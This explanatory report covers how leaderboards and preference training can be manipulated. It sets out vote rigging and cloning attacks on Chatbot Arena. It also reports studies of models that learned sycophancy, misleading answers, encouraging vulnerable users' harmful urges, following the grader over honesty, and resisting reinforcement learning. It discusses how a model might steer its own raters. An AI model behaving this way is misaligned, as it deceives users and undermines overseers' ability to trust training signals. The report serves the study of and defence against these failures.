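The researchers estimated that, if the site had no defences, the attack would cost about $440, almost all of it for learning to recognise the target. They estimated that requiring a new prompt each time would add $2.20 per action. Moving a model from fifth to first would then cost about $6,900 if the rule applied only to votes, and about $450,000 if it applied to every comparison. The operators replied in a note in the paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The researchers also pointed out that the site had always had some defences, such as bot detection.

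Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated a more efficient attack. Any one model appears in only about 1 per cent of comparisons, but votes on other pairs also affect its rank by changing its rivals' scores. With 20,000 false votes, a little over 1 per cent of the total, an attacker who used every comparison raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who used only comparisons involving that model.

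That test assumed that the attacker knew which models were being compared. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker could not always recognize them, the attacker gained an average of about five places with access to all the past votes and about three with only the published scores. In a separate test, 100,000 honest votes arriving at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

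Min and colleagues partly defended against their attacks by discarding votes that contradicted a strong prediction from past results, but the attacks still gained at least six places even under the strictest filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes for an unexpected winner.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. For many models, gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. With 10,000, the largest gain was 20 places. A simple voting rule that never refits the scores still gained up to 15 places, so the attack needs very little computing. The models that moved most easily tended to rank just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

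The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so an attacker needs about the same share of the votes on a larger leaderboard. Under the square-root threshold for evenly matched candidates, that share would shrink. If the proportion holds, a gain that takes 2,000 false votes in the smaller dataset would take about 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes.

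### Rankings that depend on a handful of votes

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody attacks it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough.

The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to check the result. This avoids testing all of the roughly 1.65 billion pairs of votes in that dataset. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but every change it reports is real. The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

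In both votes, the second-place model lost to a model ranked far below it, one 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these strongly affect a Bradley–Terry fit, because a label affects the fitted scores most when those scores make it unlikely.

| Leaderboard and judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003 per cent |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018 per cent |
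| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09 per cent |
| Search Arena, people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25 per cent |
| MT-bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7 per cent |

MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is likely because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, though it also compares only six models.

The two-vote result mostly shows that the top two models were almost tied. An outside attacker can't delete other people's votes, and moving a model past a clear leader would take far more changes. Near-ties are common on other leaderboards too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found several models in the leading group on 12 of them. A developer may therefore gain the publicity of first place from a very small change.

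### Steering without false votes

Fleisig and colleagues also tested two attacks in which every rater votes honestly. In one, someone adds copies of an existing model, chosen to help the target overtake its rivals. This counts as control because it changes the list of candidates. Ten copies raised one model from 19th to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places. In the other attack, raters choose prompts that suit the target, such as prompts in a language it handles well. This raised models by up to 15 places. Combining the two attacks raised models by up to 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten.

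Developers can also choose which of their models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that margin, the top copy would score about 20 points too high on average. The paper also simulates variants that truly differ, but it gives conflicting figures for the gain, with about 100 points from ten variants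 in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

Errors from lucky early votes shrink as new votes arrive. If a model keeps its early votes and then receives three times as many new ones, an error of 20 points falls to about five. Choosing a variant that raters really prefer has a lasting effect. Some of this is ordinary product development, but it misleads people when the variant on the leaderboard differs from the one they can use. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human raters.

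Private testing also gives companies more of the raters' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received a combined 30 per cent or so. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test built from similar prompts. Training on these prompts resembles training on a benchmark task, except that the developer learns what raters tend to ask rather than the exact questions.

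In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepted some of the criticism. It planned to say explicitly that every company may test several variants and to mark retired models, but maintained that the bias from choosing the best score "vanishes rapidly". Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of, for example, three variants at a time.

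### Safeguards in 2026

The current rules deal mainly with selective submission:

- Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nobody can pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and the site publishes the score.
- Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 labels the score of an unreleased model as preliminary until its public release. The company must provide access to the model for at least 30 days, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard.
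- Companies can still test anonymous variants before release. By December 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* added a label to the scores if a company had tested more than ten in parallel.
- LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025. In July 2025 it committed the site to sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

Sharing the votes lets outsiders check a ranking, as Huang and colleagues did with earlier data. It also gives attackers more information, which gained them about two extra places in Min and colleagues' realistic test.

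Arena guards against false votes by counting only those cast while the models are anonymous, but it also invites people to vote as often as they like. The 2025 study with the site's developers listed bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users as existing defences, and said the site was adding logins and more bot checks. The researchers acknowledged that these measures raise the cost of an attack but cannot stop someone who hires enough people.

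Fleisig and colleagues knew of no protection in use against added copies or slanted prompts. They suggest countering slanted prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also tested a defense against copies, a version of the Bradley–Terry fit that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

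## A model that writes the responses being compared

Fleisig and colleagues found that adding copies of a model can change a leaderboard even when every rater votes honestly. Something similar can happen in preference training, where raters often compare responses from an earlier version of the model that the developer will train on their labels. Supplying those responses might give the earlier version some control over the outcome, even though it doesn't vote.

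### Adding and removing candidates

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced control in the paper that contains the Hitting Set election, which appeared in a journal in 1992. A chairman knows how every voter ranks all the candidates, including some who are not yet standing, and wants candidate p to win. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, give the definitions now in use:

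- In control by adding candidates, the chairman has a fixed pool of possible extra candidates and may enter at most k of them. The 1992 version set no limit.
- In control by deleting candidates, the chairman may remove at most k candidates other than p.

The difficulty depends on the voting rule, as results collected in *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) and *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) show.

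| Rule | Making p win by adding candidates | Making p win by removing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Copeland's rule | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Maximin | NP-hard | Easy |
| Condorcet's rule | Impossible | Easy |

Condorcet's rule elects a candidate only if it beats every rival head to head. Adding a candidate can't help p, the candidate the chairman wants to elect, because p still has to beat all the old rivals. Removing candidates is easy to plan, because the chairman has to remove exactly the rivals that p does not beat. The difficulty also depends on whether the chairman wants a candidate to win or lose. Under Copeland's rule, it is easy to stop a candidate from winning by adding or removing candidates, according to *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2007).

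Adding candidates is also NP-hard under the Borda count. Suppose every rival is one point ahead of p. Each possible newcomer ranks at the bottom of every ballot except one, where it comes directly below p and above some group of rivals. Adding a newcomer gives a point to everyone ranked above it on each ballot, so p gains a point only on that group. To catch up with every rival, p needs a choice of at most k newcomers whose groups together include all the rivals, and finding such groups is a standard NP-hard problem.

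As with false votes, this problem is hard only when the list is long. If a prompt has nine responses, there are only 256 ways to choose which of p's eight competitors to remove. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) reports experiments on removing candidates from plurality elections with random ballots. Its program solved every election with up to 16 candidates but ran out of time on between half and three quarters of those with 32.

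The proofs also assume a fixed pool of new candidates whose rank on every ballot is already known. A language model is not limited to a fixed pool, because it can write new responses. However, no rater has judged those responses yet, so their effect is harder to predict. Near-copies avoid most of this difficulty, since raters will probably rank a copy next to the original.

### A worse copy that helps the original

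Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko studied this kind of control in *Cloning in Elections* (2014). They quote the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who ran for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. A copy of a candidate takes votes from the original under plurality, but it can help the original under the Borda count.

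Suppose three raters prefer response a to response b, and two prefer b to a. Response a wins three points to two. Now add b2, a slightly worse copy of b. The first three raters rank the responses a, b, b2, and the other two rank them b, b2, a.

| | a | b | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points without b2 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Borda points with b2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Average win rate without b2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
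| Average win rate with b2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Response b now wins, although every rater is honest and nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Response a wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival, while b wins 40 per cent against a and every comparison with b2. If raters compare every pair equally often, b's average win rate is 70 per cent and a's is 60 per cent. A Bradley–Terry fit to these labels puts b about 0.3 ahead of a, so it predicts that b beats a about 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40.

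*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) describes how a company can enter near-identical models on a leaderboard to benefit from noise in the scores, but this reversal can happen without noise.

The manipulation works only if raters can see that b2, the copy, is worse than b. If they could not tell the two apart and chose between them at random, b would have an average win rate of 0.45 and a would stay ahead. For b to overtake a, more than 80 per cent of the labels comparing b with b2 must prefer b.

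Elkind and colleagues proved that under the Borda count, if all voters order the copies in the same way, enough copies can make any candidate win or tie unless some rival beats it on every ballot. They also showed how many extra copies are needed. For each rival that is ahead, the number is its lead divided by the number of voters who prefer the chosen candidate to it, rounded up, and the largest of these numbers is enough for all rivals. In the example, a leads by one point and two raters prefer b, so one extra copy is enough. If only one rater in 100 preferred b, it would take 98 extra copies to draw level.

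Copying one response can help a different one. In another of the paper's elections, candidate x leads y by 9 points to 8, and all four voters rank z directly below y. Replacing z with three copies of itself gives y 16 points and x 15, no matter how the voters order the copies.

Finding the plan that takes the least effort is NP-hard if copies of different candidates can take different amounts of effort to make, but it is quick if every copy takes the same effort and voters order the copies favourably. The second case is closer to a language model, which can rewrite one response about as easily as another, so computational hardness offers little protection here.

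### Training that discounts near-copies

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, state what preference training should do when near-copies appear. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one has only a small effect, in two senses:

- the two similar responses get nearly the same score;
- the score of every response that was already there barely changes.

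For any tolerance, however small, there must be a distance at which both conditions hold. The definition assumes enough labels for the win rates in the data to match those in the population, so a failure can't result from sampling error.

Standard training fails this test even with an exact copy. In the paper's counterexample, a beats b in 64 per cent of comparisons, b beats c in 64 per cent and c beats a in 55 per cent, so response a has the highest average win rate. Because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it, adding a copy of c raises b's average and lowers a's. This puts b first, while c gains nothing from being copied.

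Taking the majority's choice on each pair, which amounts to Copeland's rule, would prevent the five-rater reversal, because a still beats both b and b2. It doesn't prevent this one, because each response beats one rival before the copy is added, and b beats two afterwards.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how unusual it is. They represent each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its coordinates in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies each pair's contribution by both responses' weights.

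Their example is a square with responses at three corners, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added next to the third, the fourth gets a weight of 0.395 and the third drops to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The researchers proved that this method is robust to approximate clones if each rater's true scores change smoothly with distance.

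They also ran a test with simulated raters. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, and then played three types of rater:

| Share of raters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30 per cent | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30 per cent | Art | Food | Romance |

The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 labels. They then repeated the training on a second set of 1,000, in which some descriptions focused on restaurants, a topic nearly the same as food. Under standard training, the highest-scoring topic changed from romance to art. With the weights, the scores stayed roughly the same.

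The rankings explain the change. If raters always followed them, romance would win 55 per cent of its comparisons with the other two topics, and art would win 50 per cent. Adding restaurants as a fourth topic raises art to 57 per cent and lowers romance to 50 per cent, because art usually beats food and romance usually loses to it.

The weights would not fully fix the five-rater example, however. If a has a weight of one half and b and b2 have a quarter each, b still comes out ahead, though by less. To do so, it now needs 90 per cent of labels to prefer it to b2, up from 80, but in the example all of them do. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that raters find close responses almost equally good. Two texts that differ only in one wrong date may be very close in an embedding, but every rater who notices the error will prefer the correct text.

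The choice of embedding also matters because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding which responses count as close. They also discuss maximal lotteries, which choose among responses at random so that no alternative would win a majority against the lottery on average. Adding exact copies does not affect this rule, but adding near-copies can, however close they are.

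### What the developer controls

A chairman in the voting theorems picks the candidates and knows the ballots. Leaving aside responses that persuade or flatter the raters, a model in training has much less power. It has no access to the tally, and developers choose the prompts and decide how many responses to draw and from which models. They also select the pairs that raters see, and can discard near-duplicates before selecting the pairs.

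The choice of which pairs to compare can by itself prevent the reversal. If raters only compare a with b and a with b2, a stays ahead, because b's extra wins all come from comparisons with its copy, b2. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first only if raters compare b with b2 more than a third as often as they compare each of the other two pairs.

When a developer draws both responses independently from the model, the result depends on how often the model produces each response. In the example, b overtakes a once b2 makes up more than 20 per cent of the responses drawn, however the rest are divided between a and b. This threshold equals a's lead among the raters, 60 per cent minus 40. A 55 to 45 split among raters would lower it to 10 per cent, and a 90 to 10 split would raise it to 80. The attack would work without the model having access to the other response in each comparison, but someone planning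 it would need a rough idea of how raters divide.

Keeping b2 common is also difficult. It gets the lowest score of the three, so training makes it rarer in the next round of comparisons. A developer who mixes in responses from other models reduces its share further.

A developer who controls the pairing can still choose pairs badly, even without interference. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) divided the average benefit users would get from the best permitted policy by the average benefit they get from the trained policy. When training must keep the policy close to its starting point, this ratio can grow exponentially with how consistently raters choose the response they prefer. If the two responses in a pair are drawn in a correlated way, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, however consistent the raters are. These are worst cases with honest raters, so they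 show that pairing matters but not how much real developers lose.

### Accidental and deliberate effects

A model can shift its own reward scores, without anyone intending it, by writing one kind of answer more often than another. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, which it rewords or reorders. The number of versions of each answer depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like.

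Repeated training adds a feedback effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that the trained policy can change which comparisons developers collect next. In the Paris example, extra food descriptions favour art. If the model then wrote mostly about art, the next round of labels would favour romance, which beats art with 70 per cent of the raters. More romance descriptions would then favour food. The scores could keep changing even if the raters' opinions stayed the same.

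The Paris test shows the accidental effect, but only with simulated raters and a dataset that the researchers built to contain copies. They say the test does not measure how common near-copies are in practice, and that ordinary answers to "describe Paris" may be more balanced. They also note that each response in a real dataset may appear in only one comparison, whereas their theorems assume many labels on every pair. How often the effect changes a real reward model is unknown.

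There seems to be no published case of a model deliberately choosing its responses to skew pooled human labels. The nearest evidence is in *Exploration Hacking*, where Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to resist reinforcement learning could do so by changing what they try during training. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about doing this when they know enough about their training. Skewing a vote among raters would be harder, because the model would also have to predict how people disagree and keep producing worse copies of a response across many prompts.

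A developer can't tell the two explanations apart from the labels alone, since honest raters would give the same labels under either one. The developer would have to examine the responses, for example by checking whether the model produces more near-copies when a prompt suggests that raters will compare its responses.

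## A model that changes what raters prefer

Theorems on voting manipulation assume that the honest voters' opinions are fixed before the attacker acts. Raters, however, often form an opinion of a response only as they read it, so the language model that wrote the response can influence that opinion. Raters may prefer a response because it is better or because it seems better when read in a hurry, and the label is the same in both cases. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more common. This can happen without anyone planning it or searching for a ballot that changes the result, so a proof that finding such a ballot is NP-hard offers no protection.

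### How training selects for agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, even false ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees in 30 per cent of its responses and corrects the user in the rest. Raters comparing the two kinds of response choose the agreeing one 62 per cent of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore scores agreement higher than correction by ln(62/38), or about 0.49. Idealised training weights responses by e^(β × score), so agreement becomes more common as β rises.

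| β | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30 per cent |
| 1 | 41 per cent |
| 2 | 53 per cent |
| 5 | 83 per cent |

The raters are equally honest in every row, and their opinions stay the same.

Shapira and colleagues proved that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(β × score) than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the false belief 1 per cent of the time, a β of 1 would raise the rate to only 1.6 per cent.

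When training is weak and the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels, whether the model learns to agree with users more or correct them more depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement to correction. A few strong rejections of agreement can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response by 60 to 40 in four fifths of these comparisons but reject it by 95 to 5 in the rest. The average log-odds is about −0.26, so training makes the model correct users more often, even though most raters prefer agreement in most comparisons.

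To test how public reward models score agreement with a user's error, the researchers added user pressure to factual questions, such as a tentatively suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The responses that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

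They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts that favoured agreement, choosing from more responses made the final answer more sycophantic. On the others it made the answer more truthful, so optimising for approval often helps. But the model was more sycophantic overall after full preference training than before it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

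On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

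According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, but it did not publish figures for how much each change contributed.

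Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was a poor check on the ratings because it relied on the same kind of people. If users reward flattery when they rate a response, they will probably also reward it when they try out a new model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

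This is good evidence that a bias in people's approval can end up in a widely used product, though it comes from users rating single responses rather than paid raters comparing pairs.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. Human evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to test a program.

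Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0 per cent | 65.1 per cent |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 per cent | 70.2 per cent |
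| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6 per cent | 47.9 per cent |

The trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly and made fewer obvious mistakes. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier model's programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward answers for being plausible but not for being correct. The model in training was given passages cut so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. When they used a newer model and the full passages, and made some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no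 longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues found faults in all three set-ups, including programming problems cut off before the end in roughly a third of cases. But they reran only one set-up, the questions with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and did not repeat the human study. Using the short passages again with the newer model also failed to reproduce the original effect, so the missing text was not the whole explanation. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Together, the two studies suggest that training selects for persuasiveness when neither the model nor its grader can tell which answer is right. Developers can often prevent this by supplying the missing information, but some questions are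 too hard for raters even with the full text.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users described harmful urges to a therapy chatbot. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges, and their background details hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

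A majority of well-behaved raters cannot outvote such a small group. The model's prompt includes the background details, so training can produce a different policy for each type of user. In effect, only the vulnerable users vote on the policy that applies to them. The simulation shows that an average over all users can hide the problem, though it does not show how often real users reward harmful advice.

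### Opinions formed on the spot

A model trying to change what raters prefer would have to overcome any settled opinions they had about the responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and often explained in detail why the response they had rejected was better.

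The swaps came after the participants had made their choices, so the experiment does not show that a model can change a label. The page also showed only one response, so participants had nothing to compare it with. Some participants who missed the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they partly remembered it. Still, the result makes a rater's written explanation weak evidence of a settled preference.

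Ghafouri and colleagues point out that preferences people construct while answering depend on what is prominent at the time. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 per cent death rate, although the facts are the same. They accept that raters often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and are more worried about judgements of harm, politics or emotional support.

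This makes it hard to say what counts as steering. A rater who reads a sound explanation and changes their mind has learned something, and a developer would want that label. For factual questions, the developer can ask whether the rater moved towards the truth. For questions of value, the usual test is whether the rater's preference has changed, but a rater who forms a preference on the spot has no earlier one to compare it with.

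Unstable labels do the most damage when the two responses are close. Wu trained reward models on data with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. Flipping the clearest comparisons left most of the reward signal intact, but flipping the closest ones nearly destroyed it. Raters are also most likely to be undecided on close comparisons, so labels flipped by a small influence on raters could do more harm than the same number of random errors.

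### Why more raters do not dilute a shared shift

Suppose 100 raters choose between responses A and B, and each is equally likely to pick either. A's margin over B has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Now suppose that something about A, such as a confident tone, raises every rater's chance of choosing it from 50 to 52 per cent. Each label then adds 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 to the expected margin.

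| Labels | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance that A wins, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 66 per cent |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 99.997 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | almost exactly 100 per cent |

Collecting more labels averages out raters' individual quirks but not the shift they share, so the biased result becomes more certain. The shift's effect on the margin grows in proportion to the number of voters, while a coalition of fixed size loses influence as the electorate grows. With 10,000 labels, the shift moves the margin as far as flipping 200 labels would, and the attacker doesn't need access to the dataset.

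A small shift in raters' preferences still doesn't change the winner when the majority is clear. If raters prefer B by 55 to 45, a shift of two points leaves B ahead by 53 to 47. But the shift has a larger effect on the trained model. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and β is 10, the shift raises A's share of the trained model's A and B outputs from 12 to 23 per cent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar reasoning to working conditions. They suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional support. In one of their examples, 20 per cent of labels come from distressed raters, and each is 15 percentage points more likely to favour a supportive response. This shifts the whole dataset by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points.

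Correlation between raters leaves the average shift at three points but makes it harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the pool is only as informative as about 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis to test because they have no direct evidence of such a shift among raters.

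### Deliberate persuasion

So far the model has influenced raters only because training rewarded responses that happened to appeal to them. A model might also argue for a particular view. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

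People in such experiments have to discuss the topic, which makes persuasion easier than in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built a general-purpose chatbot and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic arose naturally.
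- A control group used the normal chatbot.
- The last group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

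The covert chatbot had few chances to influence users' views on basic income. Forty per cent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

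Raters are in some ways closer to the people in the open conversation, because their job is to read what the model writes about whatever the prompt asks. But they usually see one or two responses rather than a sustained argument. Persuading them about a policy is also different from changing which response they prefer, and neither experiment measured preference labels.

Even the small covert effect could matter in a close count. If a model argued for the same side with everyone in an evenly split pool of 10,000 raters and won over 1 per cent of those who disagreed, those 50 people would raise that side's chance of winning from 50 to about 84 per cent. This is only a rough guide to what covert influence could do, because an effect that small is consistent with zero in the experiment.

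Deliberate steering would also require a model that acts on what it believes its raters want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior with automated graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training, and trained each one further on invented documents about what its grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. They then gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

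| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task | When they said it rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred, so the late version mostly followed the grader. The effect was much weaker early in training. The researchers also found an upward trend, averaged across 14 coding tests, when the options differed only in programming style.

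The experiment shows that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about who is scoring it. Such a model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so developers cannot use high scores alone to distinguish it from a model that behaves that way regardless of the grader. The experiment did not involve human raters, and the model did not try to change the grader's preferences.

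### Checks and their measured effects

The most direct protection is to reward correctness itself, where the correct answer is known. When Wen and colleagues did this in a further test, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Chandna and colleagues did not reward correctness directly. They achieved their gain of 23 percentage points by giving the reward model and the model in training the information they needed, along with using the newer model and making other fixes. Correctness can't be rewarded for the many labels that concern tone, tact or values, because these have no answer key.

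Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 62 to 38 split, a penalty of 0.49 would bring agreement back to 30 per cent whatever the value of β. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

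A more varied pool of raters helps only if their biases differ. If half lean two points towards A and half lean two points towards B, the shifts cancel. Recruiting different people doesn't help if flattery appeals to everyone. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who label responses to their own prompts may be especially biased, because they reward answers that match their own misconceptions. Chatbot Arena and thumbs-up buttons both collect votes this way. The researchers conjecture that having different people write the prompts and label the responses might therefore reduce sycophancy.

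Audits can find raters who answer inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others and changing the order of the responses. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This large change doesn't prove that the remaining ratings are more accurate, because a rater who always prefers the flattering response is consistent and would pass the audit.

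Standard accuracy checks are also weak at detecting damaged labels. When Wu flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Training several reward models on each version of the data and comparing them did detect the damage, but a developer would need a clean dataset to do this.

Replacing human raters with language models removes some human weaknesses and adds others. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected, and nine almost always objected. Under explicit social pressure, however, 13 models gave up their original choice in a median of 91 per cent of trials. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. Mixing in safety training improved the chatbot's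 scores on safety tests but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings looked good. This lets experts overrule those ratings, whereas in April OpenAI released the model despite testers' doubts.

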